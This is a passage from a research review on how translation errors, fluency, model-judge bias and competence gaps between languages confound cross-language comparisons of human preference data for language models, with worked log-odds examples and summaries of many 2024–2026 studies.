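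With these factors held equal, accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower on items with a translation error, depending on which model marked the errors. Among items the answering model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of cases, and the estimated overall loss based on its markings is about 4.3 points.

These figures depend on error labels of uncertain quality. Thellmann and colleagues compared the models' labels with those of professional linguists in nine languages. GPT-5.2 came closest but scored only 0.55, where 1 means that the model and the linguists marked the same passages. The association may also not be wholly causal, because a question with dense or unusual wording may be hard to translate and also hard to answer in a second language, even when the translation is good.

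The rankings of the eight models barely changed when Thellmann and colleagues removed the estimated effect of translation errors, but their method made a change in rank unlikely. The regression has a single term for translation errors, which applies the same penalty, in log-odds, to every model, so removing it raises all the scores together. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the reversal in Chinese. The regression can't show whether some models cope with errors better than others, as Kreutzer and colleagues suspected of Aya Expanse 8B. That is the important question for preference data, because a win rate depends on the difference between two models.

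### Jokes and idioms

Translation also damages some kinds of answer more than others. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026), who work at the data annotation company Appen, tested how well language models translate culturally loaded phrases. They had seven models translate five English marketing emails for readers in 15 places, including Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and Taiwan. Five native speakers in each place rated the translations from 0 to 3.

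The full emails averaged 1.68 for overall quality. GPT-5 did best, at 2.10, and Aya Expanse 8B worst, at 1.09. The raters also scored 25 individual phrases. References to holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts such as "koozies" 2.19, compared with 1.65 for idioms and 1.45 for puns. Models also left idioms in English more often than other phrases.

The set contained only four idioms and four puns, so one unusually hard pun could lower its category's average. Van Doren and colleagues found that phrases varied much more in difficulty than raters did in severity, so the small number of phrases is a bigger weakness than the small number of raters. Still, as most translators would expect, the gap between figurative phrases and the rest was large and statistically significant.

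The study's ratings suggest which choices translation would distort, although nobody in it chose between two answers. Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and one candidate answer relies on a pun while the other is plain and sincere. A translator can carry the plain toast into Hindi almost intact but will probably lose the pun, so Hindi-speaking annotators will choose the sincere toast more often than Americans do. An analyst could easily mistake this for evidence that Hindi speakers care less for humour. The annotators would not notice the problem either, because they would see only the translation, in which the punning toast seems flat. Van Doren and colleagues' raters knew when a joke was missing because they had to judge how faithful each email was to the original.

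Translated answers are therefore a poor way to compare how much speakers of different languages value humour, informality or warmth, which all depend on figures of speech. They are safer for comparing, for example, how much detail speakers want in an answer.

### Questions that belong somewhere else

A better translator can preserve some puns and will get stopping distances right, but an English question still has English content after translation. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by comparing 29 models' results on translated and native-authored tests. The translated test was MMLU, a widely used English benchmark of exam questions, in DeepL's Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian versions. It was paired with six tests that people had written in those languages. One of the six came in both Estonian and Lithuanian, so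 there were seven pairings. Like the same group's work on translation errors, this study measures benchmark accuracy, not preference.

They first compared the models' rankings on the two tests in each pair, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was highest, at 0.89, for Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams. It was lowest, at 0.51, for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events.

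A high tau is weak evidence on its own, since strong models tend to do well on any test. So the researchers asked whether a model's translated score helped predict its native score after accounting for the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly helped in four pairings and helped less reliably in two. For SwedishFacts, it did not significantly improve the prediction.

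That result could arise because SwedishFacts has the most local content, or because it is the only test in which models write their own answers instead of picking one from a list. Local content can't fully explain it, because the translated score did help to predict results on a Norwegian broadcaster's quiz about Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs. The translated score helped only a little on the Danish citizenship test, where 95% of the questions need local knowledge. With 29 models, all these estimates are rough.

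If the pattern carries over to preferences, translated prompts are a reasonable substitute for native-authored ones when the subject is much the same everywhere, as with algebra homework or a cover letter, but a more doubtful one when the subject is local. A developer who chose a model for Swedish users by its win rate on translated prompts could end up with one that those users like less than the alternatives on questions about Sweden, even if the translations contained no mistakes.

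### Can an English label serve for the translation?

Developers can save a lot of money by translating English preference data and keeping the English labels, because no one has to rate the translated text. But they must assume that the answer that won in English would also have won in translation.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this assumption in *MuRating*, though they were selecting web documents for training language models, not comparing answers to prompts. They collect judgements about which of two English documents is better, translate the documents into 17 other languages and keep the same judgements. They argue that comparisons survive translation better than scores do, because a slight change of tone can change a document's score without changing which document is better.

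Equal harm to both texts does cancel out, as it does for two equally clumsy answers. When translation harms them unequally, the result depends on how far apart they were to begin with. Suppose the gap in quality, measured in log-odds, varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of g, and the unequal part of the damage varies with a standard deviation of d. If both follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, the share of pairs in which the better text changes is

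arctan(d/g)/π

If d is 0.5, about 5% of the labels become wrong when the texts differ widely (g = 3), and about 15% when they are much closer (g = 1). Web documents range from spam to textbook chapters, whereas candidate answers often come from the same or similar models and may differ only in emphasis. More of the labels on candidate answers are therefore likely to become wrong. Chen and colleagues also discarded pairs whose English scores were nearly equal, the pairs most likely to reverse. Applied to preference data, that rule could discard many contested prompts, as could Wang and colleagues' filter.

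To test their argument, Chen and colleagues translated 200 pairs of documents into Arabic and 200 into Spanish. A model judge, GPT-4o, scored each document from 1 to 10 and separately compared the two documents in each pair, 20 times each way. The scores varied considerably between languages for documents of middling quality, while the comparisons stayed similar. But Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge only the content, not the language. People choosing between two answers get no such instruction and would struggle to follow it. The test therefore leaves out much of what a human annotator would react to.

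To build a safety filter, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, copied English labels, such as "harmful" or "safe", onto machine translations in 16 languages. They then checked 50 items in each language with people who reported knowing both that language and English. Three annotators labelled the English and translated versions of each item. The majority labels for the two versions agreed at an alpha of 0.94, averaged over the languages. If half the items were harmful, that means roughly three labels in 100 changed. Japanese was the exception at 0.76, or about 12 in 100 under the same assumption.

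That agreement seems surprisingly high, given that agreement between annotators averaged only about 0.41 across the languages. (Kumar and colleagues give an overall figure of 0.46.) Annotators often disagreed with one another about a text, yet the verdict on it hardly ever changed between English and the translation, probably because each person labelled both versions and kept to their first decision. The check shows that these translations rarely change the mind of a bilingual reader who has also seen the original. Someone who reads only the Japanese might still judge it differently.

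The annotators may not have represented the language groups well either. Only 10 of the 191 described themselves as Asian, although the languages included Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Many who labelled texts in these languages were probably not native speakers and might have missed implications that a native speaker would find threatening or obscene.

Translation is also less likely to change judgements of harm than judgements of preference. A request for help with a burglary is still recognisable in clumsy Thai. But whether a frank answer is better than a tactful one can depend on a single softening phrase, which a translator may drop without making the answer any less safe.

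None of these studies had people rate both human and machine translations of the same preference items. Van Doren and colleagues' raters saw only machine translations, and Kumar and colleagues' annotators saw only machine translations and the English originals. Professional translation, which Zhang and colleagues used in their five-country survey, probably reverses fewer preferences than machine translation does, but none of these studies estimated how many fewer.

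## How much of a rating is a judgement of how natural the text sounds?

An annotator who reads a stiffly written answer, translated or not, has to decide how much the stiffness matters. In most rating tasks, annotators only choose which answer is better, so their choice combines their opinion of the prose with their opinion of the advice.

### Direct and indirect effects

Fluency affects a choice directly when an annotator prefers an answer because it is more pleasant to read. Someone comparing two equally well reasoned answers about the friend's café may pick the one that sounds as if a native speaker wrote it, and will probably give that as the reason if asked.

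The indirect effect is harder to notice. Annotators often can't check whether an answer is right, so they judge whether the writer knows the subject partly by how the answer is written. A warning about a bad investment seems less reliable when it has a wrong preposition and an oddly chosen verb. Clumsy wording can also make an answer seem insincere, as when condolences are written in stiff, official phrases. The annotator then honestly reports that the answer was less helpful or less kind, and doesn't mention the language.

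The earlier formula for a single choice can include both effects. Suppose annotators respond to their impression of an answer's competence, which rises by b for each unit of fluency, and to their impression of how well it fits their values, which rises by a. The total weight on fluency is then

w_f + w_c·b + w_v·a

The first term is the direct effect and the other two are indirect. In the café example, clumsy wording lowered the log-odds of choosing the frank answer in the second language by 0.6. Suppose 0.3 of this was direct, 0.2 came from the answer seeming less competent, and 0.1 from it seeming less caring. If the developer tells annotators to ignore style and they obey perfectly, only the direct 0.3 goes away. The log-odds rise from −0.195 to 0.105, so 53% choose the frank answer, compared with 60% in the first group, and about half of the false gap remains.

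Asking for separate scores on fluency and helpfulness doesn't solve the problem, because each judgement can influence the other. An annotator who agrees with an answer may rate its prose generously. A better test would show some annotators a clumsy version of an answer and others a polished version, then ask both groups only whether the advice was accurate or kind.

### The wrong word for "you"

Hindi has three words for "you". *Āp* is respectful, *tum* is familiar, and *tū* is intimate or rude depending on who says it. A chatbot talking to an adult stranger would normally use *āp*. But in the café example, the chatbot may also suggest what the user could say to her friend, and most close friends would call each other *tum*.

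If the frank answer addresses the user as *tum*, some annotators will find it rude and choose the tactful answer. If it addresses the user correctly but has her call her friend *āp*, "I think this plan will fail" sounds too formal for a conversation between friends, and annotators may reject the answer as cold. Either way, the record shows a vote for tact over frankness. An annotator asked to explain the vote might well write that the answer was disrespectful, and an analyst would have good reason to count that as a statement about values.

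When annotators reject a frank answer that also uses the wrong form, correcting the form and asking them again can show which they objected to. If annotators now prefer the frank answer, they were objecting to a mistake that nearly every speaker would recognise. If they still reject it, the frankness itself may be the problem. Annotators might also disagree about how formal a machine should be, such as whether it should use *tu* or *vous* in French, but that wouldn't be a disagreement about frankness.

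### Unnatural text without translation

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, made an early attempt to measure how natural models sound in different languages. They chose 3,722 popular Wikipedia topics with articles in English, French and Chinese, and had six open models write a description of each topic in all three languages. They then compared how often the models and the human writers used each word. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

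JSD(P‖Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the word frequencies in the two sets of texts, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when both sets use every word equally often. Two samples of human writing also differ somewhat, so the useful figure is how far a model's divergence exceeds the human baseline. The table gives the divergences for three of the six models, in percent.

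| Compared with human texts | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other human texts | 23.1 | 24.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 23.3 | 28.7 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

All six models exceeded the baseline by more in French than in English, and by the most in Chinese. A company's home country did not reliably predict how close its model came to human writing in that country's language. Mistral v0.3, from a French company, came closest to human French, but Qwen2, from a Chinese company, was further from human Chinese than Llama 3.1.

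The sentence structures also showed English influence. In a Chinese essay about a school table-tennis contest, Llama 3.1 wrote that "the winner was announced". The sentence is grammatical in Chinese, but Chinese writers rarely use the passive that way. A word pattern typical of the English passive appeared 175 times in a sample of native English, 10 times in an equally large sample of native Chinese, and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. These models were small and are now old, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems.

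In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether text that a model writes directly in a language resembles translation. They trained a classifier for each of five languages to tell original text from human translations, using features such as sentence length and the frequency of common function words. The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time for German, Spanish, Greek and English, where the texts were speeches from the European Parliament, and 87.5% of the time for Pashto, where the texts were encyclopaedia articles.

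Valentini and colleagues then ran the classifiers on text by two models that were no longer new, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The German classifier labelled 60% of Gemini's passages and 38% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish the figures were 57% and 35%. Some English passages were also labelled as translated, so part of the effect may come from machine writing in general. But on a stricter set of speeches, all by confirmed native speakers, the classifier labelled hardly any of the models' English as translated, while the rates for German were 18 to 26 points higher. Some of the German effect may still come from the prompts, because the models were continuing opening sentences from English speeches, apparently machine-translated, and could have picked up their style.

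The classifiers, which looked for signs of translation, labelled Greek and Pashto passages less often than German and Spanish ones, although models have much less training text in Greek and Pashto. Valentini and colleagues suggest that less of that text is translated. A passage can be full of ordinary mistakes without resembling a translation, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the models write better Pashto than German.

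It is also unclear whether readers notice. One native speaker of German and one of Spanish each labelled 60 sentences, some written by people and some by models. The German reader marked none of Gemini's sentences as translated and 37.5% of Llama's. Those percentages suggest about eight sentences per model, so the zero is weak evidence. A reader who marks a quarter of Gemini's sentences on average would mark none out of eight about 10% of the time. The reader also saw single sentences, while the classifier was given passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

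Length matters because some of the classifier's evidence was how often a word appears, which nobody can notice from one sentence. One of its strongest signs of original German was frequent use of *auch* ("also"). The models mostly avoided rare words that give a translation away, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), but used *auch* only about as often as translators do. Guo, Conia and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to check their measure against human ratings, because annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts. Some differences these methods detect may therefore not affect preferences, though a long answer could also feel slightly wrong to readers who can't say why.

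In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) had people compare the fluency of small models trained on two kinds of web pages. Some models were trained on pages the team had machine-translated from English, and others on pages originally written in the target language. Raters saw a continuation from each kind of model, without knowing which was which, and picked the more fluent one or called a tie. The models trained on native text won more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and those trained on translations won more often in Norwegian Bokmål.

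Idahl and colleagues call these results preliminary. Of the 482 judgements, 243 were for Swedish and only 20 for Spanish. Even if the two kinds of model were equally fluent in every language, one or the other would lead in at least five of the six languages about 22% of the time by chance. Some raters may also have responded to content, since a model trained on Swedish pages probably knows more about Sweden.

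An earlier step in the same project shows that fluency scores are no easier to compare across languages than preferences are. In each of seven languages, one native speaker scored six systems' translations of ten documents, mainly for fluency. Czech and Finnish got the lowest scores across all the systems. Both languages have many word endings, which makes them hard to translate into. But each language had only one rater, so unusually strict Czech and Finnish raters could have produced the same result.

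### Marking language and culture separately

Researchers can ask annotators what is wrong with an answer instead of asking for an overall score. *JuICE* (2026) recruited 44 native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two of them read each answer, marked the words that seemed wrong, and labelled each error as cultural or linguistic. The 1,050 answers were stories, creative ideas and practical advice. Outside the United States, half the answers were in English and half in the national language.

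Two language models also marked errors, and the researchers kept only those that the human checkers accepted, 7,470 in all. The people marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer, while one model, Gemini 3 Pro, marked nearly five. Much of the final set therefore came from the models.

Some errors are easy to classify as linguistic or cultural. Calling soy milk *kacang kedelai*, the Indonesian term for soybean, is a language error. Treating the smell of jasmine as a sign of peace is a cultural error, because many Indonesians associate it with spirits and death.

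Other cases are harder to classify as cultural or linguistic. A Korean answer about school activities said, under the heading "inclusion", that pupils in wheelchairs could "pass", using an informal word borrowed from English. The explanation in the dataset calls this both culturally insensitive and linguistically awkward, and the researchers class it as a linguistic error of tone. Someone comparing that answer with another would have had both a cultural and a linguistic reason to reject it, but could only have cast a single vote.

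Rater agreement in *JuICE* suggests that people can partly separate language from culture. Human raters sorted 191 errors into eight categories with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Five of the categories were kinds of cultural error, so the raters may have agreed better on the simple division between language and culture.

Annotators also checked each other's work. They accepted from 64% of the errors a colleague had marked in American answers to 87% of those in Bengali answers. The evidence is mixed on whether people agree more about language than about culture. The Bengali answers had many obvious language mistakes and the American ones few, but Koreans and Indonesians agreed slightly more often about the English answers than about those in their own languages. These figures probably overstate how similarly two people read an answer,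 because it is easier to accept an error that someone else has explained than to find it alone. Annotators accepted the models' suggestions even more often, 84% to 93% of the time.

The researchers also suggest that obvious language mistakes may distract annotators from subtler cultural ones. Although a model had corrected the grammar of every answer beforehand, obvious language mistakes still made up 60% of the errors people marked in Bengali. Errors of tone, connotation or cultural fit, which take more interpretation, made up 36%, compared with 70% in the American answers.

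Those percentages are weak evidence of distraction, because adding language mistakes lowers the share of every other kind of error even if annotators notice just as many. The counts show no obvious drop in the other errors noticed. Bangladeshi annotators marked about one error of any kind per English answer and 2.9 per Bengali answer, of which about one needed interpretation. Some distraction remains possible, because that one could be an error of tone rather than culture, and the Bengali and English answers were different texts.

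The project's annotators didn't choose between two answers, so its data can't show how many votes an answer loses because of a clumsy phrase. But marking errors does show which words an annotator objected to, which could help an analyst interpret a vote.

### What model judges do with language

Language also affects model judges, but not in a consistent direction. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven model judges pairs of answers to exam questions, one right and one wrong, and told them to ignore the language. When the question and only one of the answers were in English, most judges tended to prefer the English answer. Zhou and colleagues then tested whether perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model and a rough stand-in for fluency, explained this preference. For one judge comparing English and Chinese answers, perplexity accounted for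 only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. They also cite earlier studies in which model judges gave lower scores to answers in languages with little training data.

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found no general preference for English. When four model judges compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, they usually called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often than the English. Yin also had a model translate 419 pairs of answers into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, which changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts. Some of these changes may be ordinary instability, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14.2% of its verdicts when the text was in Chinese, but also 13.6% of its English verdicts when Yin only swapped the order of the answers.

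None of this shows how fluency affects people's ratings. A model may assign Yoruba text a low probability because it was trained on little Yoruba, a limitation that Yoruba speakers don't share. Human annotators also usually see both answers in the same language. Where people and models did similar work, their results differed. In Idahl and colleagues' study, human raters in most languages favoured models trained on native text over those trained on translations, but ratings by a model judge, DeepSeek V3.1, showed no fluency disadvantage for the models trained on translations. In tests on *JuICE*, no model found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked.

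### Is fluency a confound?

One view is that fluency belongs in the rating because users care about it. Stiff Hindi takes more effort to read, can give offence, and may be useless in a wedding toast or a job application. If two models give the same advice and one writes better Hindi, Hindi speakers are right to prefer it. A developer who removed fluency from the ratings would no longer be ranking the models on the answers users receive.

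The opposing view is that a vote against clumsy wording is not evidence about values. In the café example, the winning answer is both more tactful and better written, so a reward model trained on the second group's votes might learn to favour tact when it should have learned to favour good prose.

The two views conflict only if the same rating is used both to choose a model and to measure cultural preferences. A developer choosing a model to release in Hindi should let fluency count towards the rating. To find out whether Hindi speakers want less frankness, the developer should compare answers that are equally well written or, if that isn't possible, adjust for fluency statistically.

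Developers can train a model to sound natural separately from training it on content. Guo, Conia and colleagues did this for fluency in Chinese. They used answers written by people as the preferred ones, and versions that a model had translated into English and back as the rejected ones, so the content stayed much the same. After training on these pairs, the divergence between Llama 3.1's sentence structures and human ones in question answering fell from 12.2% to about 9.5%. The model's vocabulary hardly changed, and its score on a Chinese knowledge test didn't fall. The measures were automatic, so they don't show whether readers preferred the new answers.

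Style and content can't always be separated, though. A native writer might add a softening phrase to make the frank answer sound natural in Hindi, which would also make it less frank. There may be no Hindi version that is both as blunt as the English and as natural. A developer could instead ask native writers for several natural versions, from blunt to gentle, and let annotators choose among them. The votes would show how frank Hindi speakers want an answer in Hindi to be, although they wouldn't give a clean comparison with English speakers.

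## What happens when the model answers better in one language than in another?

A model that writes fluent Hindi may still give less accurate answers in Hindi than in English. If a developer generates answers separately in each language, the annotator groups may judge answers of different quality. The answers may also differ in cultural content, so that the groups choose between different options. Poor or near-identical answers make annotators' choices noisier, which can make a group's preferences look more moderate than they are.

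### The same advice with a mistake in it

Suppose the frank answer in the café example supports its warning with a calculation. If the rent is 3,000 a month and each cup of coffee brings in a profit of 1, the friend must sell 100 cups a day to cover the rent. The model gets this right in English but writes 1,000 cups in the second language. An annotator who spots the mistake has a good reason to choose the tactful answer, but the choice is recorded as another preference for tact.

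In the formula for a single choice, the mistake lowers Δcompetence. If it lowers the log-odds by 0.8 for annotators who notice it, their support for the frank answer falls from 60% to 40%. If only half of the annotators notice it, the whole group splits about evenly.

Mistakes may affect frank answers more than tactful ones, because a frank answer makes definite claims and a tactful one that mostly asks questions has little to get wrong. If a model makes more mistakes in Hindi, its frank answers could therefore lose votes in Hindi across many prompts. If mistakes were equally common in both kinds of answer, they would favour neither over a large set of prompts.

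Annotators miss some mistakes, so a model loses no votes for them. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained classifiers to detect hallucinations, which they define as fluent and plausible statements that conflict with the source text or with the rest of the answer. They tested five open models in European languages and found consistently more hallucinations in languages with little training text, particularly Icelandic. Because hallucinations read well, preference votes may understate how much worse a model is in Icelandic.

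In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) measured the quality of models' answers to the kind of question that preference datasets contain. They clustered real users' English queries from the WildChat dataset and used them to write 20 advice questions with no cultural references. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated these into Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five small or mid-sized models (Qwen3-14B, Magistral, Sarvam-M and two sizes of Aya) answered each question ten times in each language, and another model, Command A, scored the answers out of 5.

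All five models scored best in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The differences were large. If the significance tests used all 1,200 answers per model, language accounts for between half and three-quarters of the variation in the ranked scores. Training matters too, since Sarvam-M and Magistral derive from the same Mistral model, but Sarvam-M, which its developers tuned for India, did well in Hindi, while Magistral did well in Chinese and Portuguese.

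A judge biased against Hindi could have produced the same pattern, so Jain and Chopra had some of the answers translated. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. Translation into English probably removed much of any clumsy phrasing in the Hindi answers, so their content was probably worse too. But the researchers tested the judge on answers that a model had been asked to write at different levels of quality, from very bad to very good, and did not compare its scores with people's.

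That is a weakness because judges' agreement with people varies by language and by task. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports one comparison in which agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.49 when the judge chose between two answers and 0.31 when it scored answers one at a time, as Command A did. Agreement was particularly low in Bengali and Odia.

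### One comparison in 23 languages

Two models seldom lose the same amount of competence when the language changes, so the better model in English may be the worse one in another language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on the same 500 prompts in 23 languages, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win-rate difference averaged 0.49 in Aya's favour, but it ranged from −0.21 in English to 0.93 in Hebrew. If there were no ties, Aya would have won about 40% of comparisons in English and more than 96% in Hebrew.

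The most likely explanation is that Qwen2.5 7B was much less competent in Hebrew than Aya, whose developers trained it specifically for multilingual use. The same model judged every language, so no human culture was involved. If people had cast these votes, an analyst might have looked for something in Aya's manner that appeals to Hebrew speakers.

Other explanations seem too weak to account for such a large difference. The prompts were machine-translated, but in the round-trip experiment translation changed the win-rate difference by much less. GPT-4o may also judge Hebrew less reliably than English. When Zhou and colleagues gave model judges a right and a wrong answer in the same language, the judges did best in European languages, less well in Asian ones and worst in African ones. But an unreliable judge picks winners more randomly, which shrinks the difference, so only a consistent bias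 against Qwen's Hebrew could have inflated it.

The number of prompts needed to find a difference also varied by language. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to show that Aya was ahead, but 300 Chinese prompts did not show which model was better. A developer who collects the same number of annotations in each language might therefore report that Hebrew speakers have a clear preference and Chinese speakers have none, even though the result reflects how far apart the two models are in each language.

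Human votes also produce different rankings in different languages. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) analysed about 89,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last among voters who wrote in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Chance may explain some of these differences, because the researchers fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes.

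*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided the arena's votes into four groups by prompt language and looked for the model or mixture of models with the best result in its worst group. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest on average, but a mixture of four models had a better worst-group guarantee. As in other arena comparisons, the voters and prompts differed between languages as well as the answers, so neither study can show why the rankings changed.

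### How large is the gap in current models?

Qwen2.5 7B and the models that Jain and Chopra tested are small, and newer and larger models have a much smaller language gap on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives scores on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, as percentages of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% in Hindi and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 96.6% and 87.0%. An earlier version of the page listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 90.1% correct in English and 58.5% in Yoruba, or 65% of its English score. The test sets differ and the figures are Anthropic's own, but the change of test is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

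The gap is larger on some other tasks. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, finds that Gemini 3.7 Flash loses little in mathematics but about six points in question answering. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks on a simulated phone, such as finding emails and arranging meetings, translated into ten languages. It counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

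| Task | Model | English | Other languages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 (low-resource languages) | *DeepSEA* |
| Question answering | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.9 | 81.7 (low-resource languages) | *DeepSEA* |
| Phone errands | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 (average of ten) | Caciolai and colleagues |
| Phone errands | GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 (average of ten) | Caciolai and colleagues |
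| Phone errands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 (average of ten) | Caciolai and colleagues |

Annotators normally see one attempt, not the best of three. On single attempts, the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14.0 points instead of 9.1, because the model could usually do the task in another language but did so less reliably. Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to translation defects in the tasks and 10% to the automatic checker. They used a language model to make these attributions, and human annotators agreed with it in 128 of 140 cases.

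In a family of four Qwen models, the gap between English and the other languages widened from 8.1 points in the smallest to 12.7 in the largest. But the largest also scored much higher in English. Its average in the other languages was about 60% of its English score, compared with 55% for the smallest, so the gap was slightly smaller in relative terms.

Newer models also perform worse in some languages on web browser tasks. In *LoWAgent* (2026), GPT-6 Luna's performance dropped by 15.6% in Urdu and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 16.6% in Amharic.

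None of these tests includes a request for advice about a friend, and a model that answers exam questions equally well in two languages may still write better in one. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compares benchmark scores with Chatbot Arena ratings for three open models, each in two versions. Scores on multilingual knowledge and mathematics tests did not track the ratings (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.09), but scores on a test of how much meaning survived round-trip translation tracked them closely (0.94). With only six data points, the low correlations are very uncertain. The researchers also chose models of similar strength, which makes it harder for any test to predict the ratings.

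On that translation test, the leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 in widely used languages and below 50 in languages with little training text. *M-GATE* (2026), which tracks models by release date, finds that the gap is narrowing. Average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in languages with little training text and from 0.82 to 0.85 in well-resourced ones. The best recent models score about 0.74 in the languages with little training text.

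Differences in factual competence between languages may now be a minor confound in preference studies that use a leading model in French or Hindi on everyday prompts. They remain a serious confound for Yoruba, for small models and for long tasks. They also affect existing datasets, because the answers in those datasets came from older models.

### Different advice in different languages

A model can be equally competent in two languages and still give different advice in each. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested something similar to the café example. They translated 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum into 12 languages. Eight models answered, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

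The researchers used two methods to get answers for each language. In native-language generation, the model read and answered the question in that language. In persona prompting, it answered the original English question in English after being told to respond as a native speaker of the other language. In a separate task, the models picked one of three actions for each question: confrontation (raising the problem directly with the person or someone in authority), disengagement (pausing or avoiding contact), or redirection (compromise, mediation and other less direct approaches).

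| Method | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Native-language generation | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| Native-speaker persona, in English | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

Changing the language reduced confrontation by 5.3 points, compared with 1.8 for changing only the persona. A developer therefore can't use English answers from a "Korean" persona as a substitute for what the model would write in Korean. Advice written in the other languages was also more formal, concrete and attentive to the other person's feelings than the persona answers.

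Translation errors may have contributed, since a model may recommend something cautious when a translation leaves it unclear what happened. But when Won and Hu kept only the best-preserved translations, models still chose confrontation less often with native-language generation than with persona prompting, in the same languages as before. Won and Hu warn that the results describe models, not how speakers of these languages would advise a friend.

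Even a shift of five points can create a false difference between groups. Suppose a developer generates two answers to each prompt, and each answer recommends confrontation with the probabilities in the table, 34.1% in English and 28.8% in the other language. Both groups have the same values, and 60% of each prefer the confrontational answer when they have one of each kind. The share of winning answers that recommend confrontation is then

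p² + 2p(1 − p)·0.6

where p is the probability that an answer recommends confrontation. The first term covers pairs in which both answers do, and the second covers mixed pairs. The result is 39% in English and 33% in the other language. An analyst who counts the winning answers would conclude that the second group likes confrontation less. If the analyst counts only mixed pairs, both groups come out at 60%.

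To look for broader cultural content in their models' answers, Jain and Chopra translated every answer into English and had the judge assign it to one of six cultures: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. The judge assigned most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question, even though the questions contained no cultural references. But it had to choose a culture for every answer, so a single mention of rupees might have been enough for it to label an otherwise general answer "Indian".

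They also tested Qwen3-14B on more than 750 questions about 29 regions from CulturalBench, a test of cultural facts, in English and five translations. Accuracy differed between languages by more than chance would explain (H = 45.5, p ≈ 10⁻⁸), while adding random strings of characters to the questions made no comparable difference. Some of the difference between languages may come from mistranslated questions, and the result doesn't show that asking in Hindi, for example, helps with questions about India.

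Other studies suggest that language only modestly changes the values a model expresses. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models' values in English and Chinese. Most comparisons showed no significant difference, though GPT and DeepSeek each differed significantly between the two languages on two dimensions, including long-term orientation.

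In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models estimated how people in different societies would rate everyday behaviour. Their estimates varied more when they were asked in the local languages of 16 societies, but every model's estimates still varied less between societies than people's own ratings in a survey. The menus of answers may therefore be too similar across languages as often as they are too different. More traditional answers in Hindi, which some models gave in the Community Alignment survey, can create a false gap, while answers with the same outlook in every language can hide a real one.

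### When choices become noisier

Poor answers can also make annotators less consistent. Someone who can't follow an answer, or can't tell whether its figures are right, has less to go on and might choose differently on another day. A small change to the earlier formula captures this:

P(A over B) = σ(s·Δu)

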